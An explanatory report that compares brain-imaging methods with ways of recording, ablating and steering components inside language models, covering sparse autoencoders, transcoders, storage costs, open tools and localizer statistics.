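# Watching which components of a language model are active during a run: methods inspired by brain imaging

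## What brain imaging and the AI microscope measure

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's output from the numbers inside the network. Today it mainly studies large language models, which write text one word or word fragment at a time. These models learn their methods during training on large amounts of text rather than being programmed line by line, so their developers have to discover afterwards what those methods are. One way is to record which parts of the network become active while it processes a piece of text, as a neuroscientist might record activity in a brain.

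On 27 March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published two papers on a tool that shows which parts of a language model are active for a given prompt, and at which word. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's post introducing the papers to general readers, calls the tool "a kind of AI microscope". The researchers used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one example, the model was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had to write a second line that rhymed. Parts representing "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

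Journalists explained the tool by referring to brain scans. MIT Technology Review reported the same day that Anthropic was inspired by "brain-scan techniques used in neuroscience", in a sentence that the user tomatoguy quoted on Slashdot in *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings*. Kahn (2025) likened the tool to functional MRI in Fortune's *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*. Perrigo's article in Time, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, described imaging a person's brain to see which parts light up.

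Anthropic's own post that day credited neuroscience in general and never mentioned a brain scan. One of the two papers, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), borrowed from cell biology instead. It supposes that "features", the parts of a model that the tool picks out, are to the model what cells are to an organism, and it compares the map of connections between features to a "wiring diagram" of the brain. It also warns against taking the cell comparison too literally, because the definition of a feature, unlike that of a cell, is not yet settled. The microscope comparison dates back to at least 2020, when an article on the website Distill, reproduced in slides from Princeton University, likened pictures of the inside of a network to what people saw through the first microscopes.

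The scanner comparison comes from Anthropic as well as from journalists. An undated company information sheet, *Unlocking AI understanding*, compares Anthropic's methods to "MRI scans, EEG". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an "MRI for AI" as a goal, a checkup that would find a wide range of faults in a model, such as a tendency to deceive. He bet on reaching it within five to ten years.

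The microscope is a better comparison for Anthropic's 2025 tool than the brain scan. A typical research brain scan produces a statistical map of where activity was higher in one condition than in another over many trials, whereas Anthropic's tool traces a single prompt and compares no conditions. Other researchers, however, have applied the statistical methods of brain imaging directly to language models, and readers need to know what a scanner records to follow that work.

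### What functional MRI records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, detects changes in the oxygen content of blood. When a region of the brain becomes active, it uses more glucose and oxygen, and the blood vessels deliver more fresh blood than it needs. The scanner can detect the resulting change because haemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. According to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*, the signal is slow, peaking five to six seconds after the activity and returning to its baseline after twelve to fifteen, whereas a nerve impulse takes milliseconds. The signal is also faint relative to the noise. It usually changes by 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, with a maximum of 5 per cent in the primary visual cortex.

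The scanner takes one reading for each small block of tissue, called a voxel. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, using figures from 2004, describes a voxel as the size of a grain of rice and puts the number in a brain at about 150,000. Scanners have since gained finer resolution, but *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery* notes that many studies still use voxels several millimetres across, because smaller ones give too weak a signal.

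Estimates of the number of cells in one voxel differ more than tenfold. For a block of about one cubic millimetre, *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* gives one to two million neurons and other cells. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* gives 16,000 to 24,000 neurons for a block of similar size, plus about twice as many glia, the brain's supporting cells. Even on the lower count, one reading pools the activity of thousands of neurons, and a better scanner would only partly help. *What multiplexing means for the interpretation of functional MRI data* argues that the neurons in even the smallest voxel respond to several mixtures of local and distant input, so there is no single computation to identify.

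Researchers can therefore learn very little from a voxel's raw reading, so they work with a **contrast**, the difference between two conditions. In the simplest design, a person lies still for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds and lies still again, and software compares each voxel's signal during the task with its signal at rest. Careful experimenters replace the rest periods with a control task that resembles the real one in everything except the ability under study. To find areas that respond to language, for instance, they have people read both sentences and strings of invented words, so that the effects of seeing letters and moving the eyes roughly cancel.

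A **functional localizer** is a short contrast of this sort that researchers run on each participant before the main experiment to find the area they want to study, because its position varies slightly from person to person. Neuroscientists also look for **co-active networks**, sets of regions whose signals rise and fall together over several minutes, often while the person rests.

Contrasts, localizers and network searches show what correlates with a task, but a region may be active during a task that doesn't depend on it. Evidence about causes has to come from interference with the region. After a **lesion**, such as damage from a stroke, a neurologist infers what the lost tissue did from what the patient can no longer do. With **stimulation**, an experimenter applies an electric current or magnetic field to a region and observes what changes. In animals, researchers can use optogenetics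 to switch chosen neurons on or off with light.

### What happens during a language model's run

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The model follows the same process each time it continues a text.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. It keeps one vector at each token position throughout the run, and together these vectors form the **residual stream**. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The vector at the word "Dallas" starts out representing little more than the token's identity, and the layers add further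 information to it.

A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions. At the position of "is", it assigns a weight to each token so far, and it adds to the vector there a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. This is how something about Dallas can reach the end of the sentence, where the model needs it. Each attention block contains a number of attention heads, which do this side by side with different weights. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. If x is the vector at one position, and one leaves out some rescaling, a layer in most models does the following:

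x becomes x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x becomes x + W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

The second line is the MLP. W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers set during training, called parameters or weights. W₁ turns x into a longer list, f is a simple function (in the simplest version, it replaces negative numbers with zero), and W₂ turns the result back into a vector of the original length. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

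An **activation** is the number that one part of the model takes at one token position during a run. In this report, a **component** is any part whose activity someone records. Two kinds are easy to confuse. A **neuron** is one element of the longer list that f produces in the middle of the MLP, while a **unit** is one coordinate of a whole layer's output vector. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common size among the smaller openly available models, has 131,072 units, close to the number of rice-grain-sized voxels in a brain.

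A brain scan records activity over clock time, whereas in a language model, when a component becomes active means at which token position and layer. For example, saying that the "rabbit" components became active before the second line means that they had high activations at the token for the line break.

### Ablation and steering

**Ablation** is the counterpart of a brain lesion. A researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or to an average value, and sees what the model can no longer do. Zero is sometimes a bad choice. If a component's activation is normally close to some large value, the later layers never received a zero from it in training, and the output may get worse for reasons unrelated to the component's job. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this objection to several attempts to find a "language network" in a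 model. Setting the activation to its average over many texts removes the information specific to the current text and keeps the value within its usual range.

An ablation also needs a comparison, because removing enough components of any kind will make a model worse. The usual comparison is to remove an equal number of components picked at random. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that ablating the 0.5 per cent of units that responded most to grammatical agreement had an average effect of 5.34 per cent on a grammar test, against 0.97 per cent for random units. Ablating the top 5 per cent had an effect of 15.17 per cent, but ablating as many random units had an effect of 12.72 per cent, so most of the damage did not depend on which units were removed.

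Some researchers ablate parameters instead of activations. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports setting to zero the top 1 per cent of parameters within a region important to all the languages studied. This raised the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by several orders of magnitude. Ablating parameters is more like a stroke than ablating activations is, because the damage persists across runs until someone restores the weights.

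**Steering** is the counterpart of brain stimulation. A researcher raises, lowers or reverses a component's activation during a run. Anthropic likens its own experiments to altering brain activity with electrical or magnetic currents. When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" part from the model's internal state at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a part standing for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but did not rhyme. To reverse a component, Lindsey and colleagues held it at a negative multiple of its original value. In a cruder demonstration in 2024, Anthropic kept a component for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified, and the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation. Amodei compares this to "zapping" a precise part of someone's brain.

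| In a brain | In a language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI scan: blood oxygen in each voxel | Recording: the activation of each component at each token position | The scan is indirect and seconds late |
| Contrast: signal during a task minus signal during rest or a control task | Contrast: activation on target inputs minus activation on matched control inputs | A model can take any number of inputs |
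| Functional localizer: a short standard contrast for each participant | Functional localizer: a fixed set of target and control inputs that picks out the components preferring the target | Brains differ from person to person; copies of a model are identical |
| Co-active network: regions whose signals rise and fall together | Components whose activations rise and fall together across texts | A model has no resting state, since it computes nothing without input |
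| Recording from a single neuron | Close study of one component over many texts | A probe reaches few neurons, and only for a while |
| Wiring diagram | Attribution graph: which features contributed to which on one prompt | The diagram shows lasting connections; the graph holds for one prompt |
| Lesion | Ablation | The researcher can undo an ablation |
| Stimulation | Steering | The researcher can set one component to an exact value |

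### Where the analogy breaks

The differences in the right-hand column mostly favour the person who studies models. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, listed them in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, with limited choice of which ones. Someone with access to a network's parameters can record every neuron on millions of inputs. They can also read the strength of every connection, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show.

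The recording also has no noise, because the researcher saves the same numbers that the next layer uses in its computation, rather than measuring activity indirectly through blood flow. *The Brain from Within* points out that people who repeat a task in a scanner do not always show activity in the same areas. A model with unchanged parameters, by contrast, produces the same activations each time it runs on the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences when the hardware adds numbers in a different order. Normally, the only randomness is in how software picks the next token, and a researcher can remove it by supplying the text in advance.

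Because a model's run can be repeated exactly, intervening is far more informative than it can be in a brain. A researcher can run a prompt twice, change one component in the second run, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. Exact repetition also changes the role of statistics. fMRI studies need them to separate a faint signal from measurement noise, but a model has no measurement noise, so a statistical test can only help show whether a result from one set of texts would hold for similar texts.

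Even with complete access to a language model, its activity is hard to interpret, because most single neurons respond to many things with no evident relation to one another. The likely reason is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Brain scans also mix signals, because each voxel covers many neurons, but in a model the mixing occurs even within single neurons, the smallest parts one can record.

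Perrigo writes that the researchers could see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active, but this is true only of the neurons. The features belong to a second network, which Anthropic trained to imitate the MLPs of the first, imperfectly, with parts that are easier to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million such features and still had to add "error nodes" to represent what the features missed. They copied the attention weights from the original run and held them fixed, because the second network does not imitate attention. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

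Josh Batson, one of the researchers, told Kahn in March 2025 that in another year or two people would know more about how these models think than about how people think, "because we can just do all the experiments we want". He is right about the experiments, but at the time his team needed a few hours of human work to make sense of one prompt of a few dozen words. They already had complete recordings, and the delay came from interpreting them.

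### Two families of methods

Researchers have responded to this problem in two ways. Some keep the model's own units and borrow the statistics of brain imaging. The central example is a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, described in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). They ran a localizer for the brain's language areas on language models and found units whose ablation impaired the models on language tasks. This approach takes little compute, needs no second network, and works on any model whose activations researchers can record. Its results are about groups of units, and a group can be selective for language even if each unit in it also responds to many other things.

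The weakness is that the group depends on how it is selected. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an audit of 17 models for neurons selective for Chinese and for English. Ablating the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English-selective neurons reliably hurt English more in only five. Changing the measure of a neuron's importance could even change which language showed the effect. The results still supported the more modest claim that most models have some language-specific structure that can be located.

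The other response is to build a microscope by training a second network whose features are active on few inputs and often match a concept a person can name. Anthropic had found millions of such concepts in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet, before it traced the connections between features in 2025. With this tool, a researcher can describe a single step in a single answer, which is impossible with an average over a group of units. Because the second network imitates the model imperfectly, Lindsey and colleagues treat what they see through the microscope as a hypothesis about Claude and test it by intervening in Claude itself.

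Researchers can use more than one family of methods. A contrast is a subtraction, so they can compute it as easily for a learned feature as for a unit.

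## Choosing and recording the components

Before computing a contrast or following a single answer, researchers have to decide which of the model's numbers to save. The options differ in how likely an individual number is to have a clear meaning and in how much disk space they take.

### Components the model already has

**Residual-stream units** are the easiest to record because every language model has them and there are only a few thousand per layer. However, nothing in the architecture ties a concept to a single coordinate. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through weight matrices, so an engineer could rotate the space, mixing all the coordinates together, and adjust the matrices to match. The resulting model would produce practically the same outputs.

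**Neurons** are different because the MLP applies its function f to each one separately. A rotation at that point would change the outputs, which may lead training to align concepts with individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with coordinates of the MLP's output, after W₂ has mixed the neurons together. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, which should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They looked for the smallest set of components that preserved this preference when they set all the others to their average activations. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. With a better method of ranking the components, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost perfectly. It therefore matters a great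 deal whether a study that recorded "the MLP" did so before or after W₂.

**Attention heads** are far fewer, with 1,024 in a model that has 32 layers of 32 heads. A researcher can get one number per token from a head by taking the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, or the attention weight it gives to a chosen earlier position. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's methods paper, does not use heads or whole MLP blocks as building blocks because such large components play many unrelated roles across different texts.

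**Experts** exist only in mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the strongest open models today. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one. At each token position, a small network called the router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. The router's choices therefore show which experts were active, without an activation threshold. This record is coarse, because one expert has hundreds or thousands of neurons. Developers also usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly across experts, so a choice can reflect that balancing as well as the content of the text.

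### Superposition

Most neurons don't stand for a single concept, so they aren't ideal components. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, a prompt that called for translating the Russian word for "red". They found no "red" neuron in the layer they studied. Three neurons were active, and each also responded to unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

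A small example shows how superposition can produce them. Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to store three concepts, A, B and C. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a concept, a later layer multiplies the stored pair by that concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. If only A is present, the test for A gives 1 and the tests for B and C give −0.5. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the results for B and C, so the model can recover any one of three concepts from two numbers without error. When A and B occur together, however, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for A and B each give about 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, as is the case for most concepts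 in ordinary text.

If we record only the first of the two numbers, we get a positive value for A and negative values for both B and C, so the number responds to all three concepts but we can't use it to identify any of them.

Larger vectors leave much more room. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so a model can fit in many more than 4,096 directions that barely interfere. But the small overlaps add up. When 100 concepts are present at once, they typically shift the result of a test for another concept by about √100/64, or 0.16, on a scale where the concept itself would give 1.

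### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts are directions, and only a few are present at a time, then a second network might be able to find the directions. The **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, is the simplest network of this kind. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it with two equations, where x is a vector of activations from the model:

f = σ(E · x + b)

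x̂ = D · f + b′

The first equation, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f, with one number per feature. The second, the decoder, uses f to build x̂, a copy of x. Each column of D is a direction, and the matching number in f is the amount of that direction in x. Training adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (the number of non-zero entries in f)

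The first term penalises a bad copy and the second penalises the use of many features. Researchers set λ to choose the balance.

The function σ determines which features are active. In JumpReLU, each feature has its own threshold, learned in training. Inputs above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. With a threshold of 2, an input of 1.5 gives 0 and an input of 3 gives 3. An older design without thresholds could reduce the 1.5 to zero only by subtracting at least that much from every input, which would also shrink the 3. A common alternative, top-k, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

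A sparse autoencoder shows what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. A **transcoder** has the same design, but it takes the vector that enters an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output. Each of its features is a small piece of the MLP's computation that detects one direction in the input and writes another to the output. This makes it easier to connect features to each other. If researchers hold the attention weights fixed, they can calculate one transcoder feature's direct contribution to the input of a later one with a simple multiplication.

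McDougall and colleagues also trained "skip" transcoders, which add a term W_skip · x, computed directly from the input, to the output. This term handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, and the transcoders copy the MLP more accurately with the same number of active features.

### The cross-layer transcoder

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept tends to appear many times. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Anthropic addressed this with the **cross-layer transcoder**, whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. On the same prompt, it reduced the chain to features in layer 1.

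For each layer ℓ, let x(ℓ) be the residual stream and y(ℓ) the output of the model's MLP. The encoder computes the feature activations at that layer:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

The predicted MLP output then adds up contributions from the features of every layer so far:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

D(2→ℓ), for example, is the table of weights through which features at layer 2 write to layer ℓ. A feature in an early layer therefore has a different output direction for each layer above it, and it can contribute strongly to one and hardly at all to another. Training minimises the sum of two losses over all layers:

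reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity penalty = λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

The penalty sums over every feature, where a is the feature's activation and ‖d‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all its output directions. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the total behaves roughly like a count of active features. The constant c sets how quickly each feature's contribution levels off. Multiplying by ‖d‖ prevents the network from lowering its penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the output directions to compensate.

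Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders of several sizes, from 300,000 features upwards, on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest two compare as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
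| Tokens used in training | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

In both cases fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active at a given token. In the smaller model, that comes to about five per layer. The method's main attraction is that a person can hope to look through a list that short. But for Haiku, the features miss roughly a fifth of the variation in the MLPs' outputs, and errors in one layer affect the next. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with features in place of its MLPs, it gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

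Writing to many layers also risks hiding steps that the original model takes. In the per-layer version of the Copenhagen example, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthened each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the original model does work that way, their simpler picture is unfaithful to it.

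### Whether learned features beat neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders, and thresholded neurons, which are the model's own neurons with every activation below a cutoff set to zero. They scored each on how well it reproduced the MLPs, how many components were active, and how well another language model could interpret the components. Cross-layer transcoders came first on every measure, and neurons came last by a wide margin. A cross-layer feature has many more parameters than a per-layer one, so comparing equal numbers of features favors cross-layer transcoders. When both were trained with the same amount of compute, cross-layer transcoders still did better on some measures and about as well on the others.

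Two studies from 2026 report much better results for neurons. When Arora and colleagues ranked components with their improved method, sets of neurons were about as small and as faithful as sets of SAE features, and they didn't require training a second network. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders again. They kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and at first got the same poor result as Anthropic. They then trained one additional table of weights to correct the output. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, although the neurons still reproduced the MLP's output vectors less accurately. It seems that some of what a transcoder learns to copy has little effect on the model's predictions.

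They also found many transcoder features whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron, and called these "neuron features". In the later layers of Gemma 3, neuron features accounted for 58 per cent of all feature activations in the smallest model they tested and 83 per cent in the largest.

The other features were less reliable. Only about 22,000 of the million features in one transcoder had a close match in a second transcoder that differed only in its random starting weights. Nearly half of those 22,000 were neuron features, and the MLP has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. A feature that disappears when training is repeated is poor evidence about the model. Some of this instability may come from the top-k method used to train these transcoders. In JumpReLU transcoders, the kind Anthropic uses, a substantial number of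 features recurred without matching any neuron.

Learned features have an advantage for rare and specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for components that respond to particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases from web text. For 75.6 per cent of the phrases, the text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero, but it was 20.1 per cent in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, probably because such models have many more neurons. In the "red" example, the transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons into a cleaner signal for the colour.

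This evidence does not overturn Anthropic's results on Haiku, because it comes mostly from per-layer transcoders on models of up to 27 billion parameters, and Shabalin and Piotrowski took only a preliminary look at cross-layer ones. For anyone working with an open model, though, a sensible starting point in later layers is now the strongest neurons, which require no extra training and often carry the same information as learned features. Learned features are more likely to be worth training in early layers, where few of them match a neuron, and for concepts too specific to have a neuron of their own.

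### Recording a run

Software records activations through **hooks**, which are short functions that the program calls whenever the run reaches a certain point in the model. A hook receives the activations at that point and can save them or, for ablation and steering, change them before the run continues. Each point has a name. For example, the model card for *Gemma Scope 2* uses "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre" for the residual stream as it enters block 8. Hooks require access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't record from commercial models such as Claude.

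The next choice is which **token positions** to keep. Most models place a special token at the start of every text, and its activations are often enormous and unrelated to the content. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports that these tokens made transcoder training unstable until the researchers discarded them. McDougall and colleagues excluded start, end and padding tokens from their statistics. Position also matters among ordinary tokens because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at the third word of a sentence can't reflect the fourth. Researchers therefore often record at the last token to study a whole prompt, and they record just before the planned words to study planning, as Anthropic did at the line break in the rhyming poem.

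A study that compares whole texts needs one number per component per text, so it has to **pool** activations over tokens, for example by taking their average or maximum. This choice can change the result. Suppose one component has an activation of 8 at one token in a 40-token text and zero elsewhere, while another stays at 0.2 throughout. Both average 0.2, but their maximums are 8 and 0.2. The average suits components that respond to a general property of a text, such as its language, and the maximum suits those that respond to a single word. The average can hide a neuron whose positive and negative activations cancel. The maximum tends to rise with the length of the text, so the target and control texts should be equally long.

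Finally, researchers have to define when a component counts as **active**. For learned features with JumpReLU, training has already set the threshold, so any activation above zero counts. But a neuron's activation in a current model is almost never exactly zero. In most of these models, it is the product of two numbers, one of which can be negative, so a neuron can be strongly positive for one kind of input and strongly negative for another. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend treating the two signs as separate components and keeping about 64 of the strongest in each layer. They set a separate cutoff for each layer because the typical size of activations varies a lot between layers.

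A strict cutoff also makes neurons easier to interpret. In the same study, the texts that most activated a neuron scored about as high on an automated test of coherence as those that most activated a transcoder feature. When the texts came from the neuron's whole range of activation, its score fell well below the feature's. A claim that a neuron "responds to" something may therefore hold only for its highest activations. A component that is active nearly everywhere provides little information. McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty that removed every feature active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and they found rarer features somewhat easier to explain.

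### How much space a recording needs

The size of the recording can vary several thousandfold depending on which component is recorded. The table shows the storage needed per token for a model with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and 14,336 neurons and 32 attention heads per layer, as in Llama 3.1 8B. Each activation takes 2 bytes. The row for experts assumes a mixture-of-experts model that also has 32 layers and runs eight experts in each.

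| What to save for each token | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron | 32 × 14,336 × 2 bytes | 918 kB |
| Every residual-stream unit | 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 262 kB |
| The 64 strongest neurons per layer, with their indices | 32 × 64 × 4 bytes | 8 kB |
| The size of each attention head's output | 32 × 32 × 2 bytes | 2 kB |
| 235 active learned features, with their indices | 235 × 6 bytes | 1.4 kB |
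| The experts that ran | 32 × 8 × 1 byte | 0.3 kB |

The figure of 235 comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose layer sizes Anthropic has not published, so the comparison is only illustrative. Each feature needs 6 bytes, 4 of which hold an index that can reach 30 million. Over a million tokens, or about ten novels, the units would fill 262 GB and the features 1.4 GB.

Saving only the active features loses whatever the second network failed to reconstruct. This is rarely a serious problem when studying a finished model, because the researcher can run the same text again and record something else. Training a transcoder, however, requires the full vectors from every layer for hundreds of millions of tokens. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, gives figures for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with only 16 layers. Training on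 300 million tokens needed about 20 TB of stored activations. Rounding each number to a single byte and compressing the files reduced this to about 4 TB, but the rounding introduced an error of 12.5 per cent.

### Open tools and the cost of training

Most researchers can avoid this expense, because others have published trained features for many open models. The main program for using them is *circuit-tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), which finds the features active on a prompt, graphs their connections and lets the user change the features. It works with Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and its tutorial runs on Google Colab's free GPUs. Most of the feature sets it lists are per-layer transcoders, with cross-layer ones for only three models. One of these is a set of 2.5 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, far fewer than the 30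 million that Anthropic used.

Neuronpedia is an open-source website where people can search more than 50 million features and other directions, see the texts that activate each one, and use them to steer a model, without installing anything. In 2026 it added HeadVis, Anthropic's browser for attention heads, and interp-engine, a faster program for running such experiments.

The most complete set of features is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at three points (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP), as well as transcoders. Most of these have about 16,000 or 256,000 features per layer, and selected layers have up to a million. Only the two smallest models have cross-layer transcoders. *Announcing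 Gemma Scope 2* says that the team had made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority, so there may not be a third set.

Other groups have since released SAEs for newer models. By October 2026 Neuronpedia listed SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, as well as Qwen Scope, a collection from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a set for three chat versions of Qwen 3. Some sets have a narrow purpose. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a recent model, but its developer trained it only on programming text, so it may miss concepts that rarely appear in code.

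Anyone whose model or subject is missing from these sets has to train a second network. Training one for a single layer takes little computing time. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) took about four hours, including the time to collect the activations. Cross-layer transcoders take much more, and the computing time rises steeply with the size of the model. Draye and colleagues trained one with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, or 136 processor-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 H100-hours for two million features on a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 for five million features on the 9-billion version. At $3 per H100-hour, those two runs would cost about $630 and $11,500, before storage and failed attempts.

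## Finding the units that respond to a task

Once researchers have recorded a model's activations, they need a way to pick out the few components that respond to the ability they want to study. Many use a version of the functional localizer from brain imaging. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted it to language models, and several later studies build on their procedure:

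1. Choose a set of target inputs that call for the ability, and a set of control inputs that resemble them in other respects.
2. Run the model on every input and save one number per unit per input, either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens.
3. For each unit, compute a t-statistic, which measures how consistently the unit is more active on the targets than on the controls.
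4. Rank the units from all layers together and keep the top 1 per cent.
5. Ablate those units, test the model on other material that calls for the same ability, and compare the damage with that from ablating equally many random units.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 131,072 units, the fourth step leaves 1,310.

The studies use Welch's version of the t-statistic. If n is the number of inputs in a set and s² is the variance of the unit's activation over that set, then

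t = (mean on targets − mean on controls) / √(s²(targets)/n(targets) + s²(controls)/n(controls))

Here is an example with invented activations. A unit takes the values 2.0, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.8 on four sentences, and 0.9, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.3 on four strings of made-up words. Its means are 2.4 and 1.2. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.40 for the sentences and 0.20 for the strings, and dividing each by n − 1, or 3, gives variances of 0.133 and 0.067. So

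t = (2.4 − 1.2) / √(0.133/4 + 0.067/4) = 1.2 / 0.224 = 5.4

Suppose another unit takes the values 9, 1, 7 and 3 on the sentences and 2, 6, 0 and 4 on the strings. Its means, 5 and 3, are further apart than the first unit's, but its values vary so much that t is only 0.9, and it ranks far below the first unit.

The t-value rises with the number of inputs. If both units kept the same means and variances over 240 sentences and 240 strings, their t-values would be about 42 and 7. At that sample size even a small difference can pass an ordinary significance test, so a researcher who wants a short list has to select units by rank. But a ranking always has a top 1 per cent, even when the two sets of inputs don't differ in any interesting way. The list alone is therefore no evidence that a model has specialised units, and most of the evidence has to come from the ablation in the last step.

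### Two methods from 2023

An earlier study copied brain imaging more literally. Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023), in *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, used a block design, in which periods with and without a task alternate. Their model was Galactica-125M, a small model that Meta had trained on scientific text. Each experiment had eleven "off" blocks, with prompts on miscellaneous topics, and ten "on" blocks, with prompts on a single topic such as palaeontology or pathology. A block consisted of one prompt, to which the model added up to ten tokens. The researchers saved 259,744 values for every token it generated, joined them into time series, and fitted a simple equation to each series:

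activation = baseline + b × (1 in an "on" block, 0 in an "off" block)

They counted a value as active if b differed significantly from zero after a correction for the number of tests. The active sets overlapped much more between runs on the same topic than between runs on different topics. Of the different topics, medical imaging and pathology overlapped the most. The researchers could tell which of the five topics a new run's prompts were about by comparing the run with the sets from four earlier runs. When they contrasted miscellaneous prompts with other miscellaneous prompts, no value was consistently active. They did not ablate anything, so the study does not show whether the model used these values to write about the topic.

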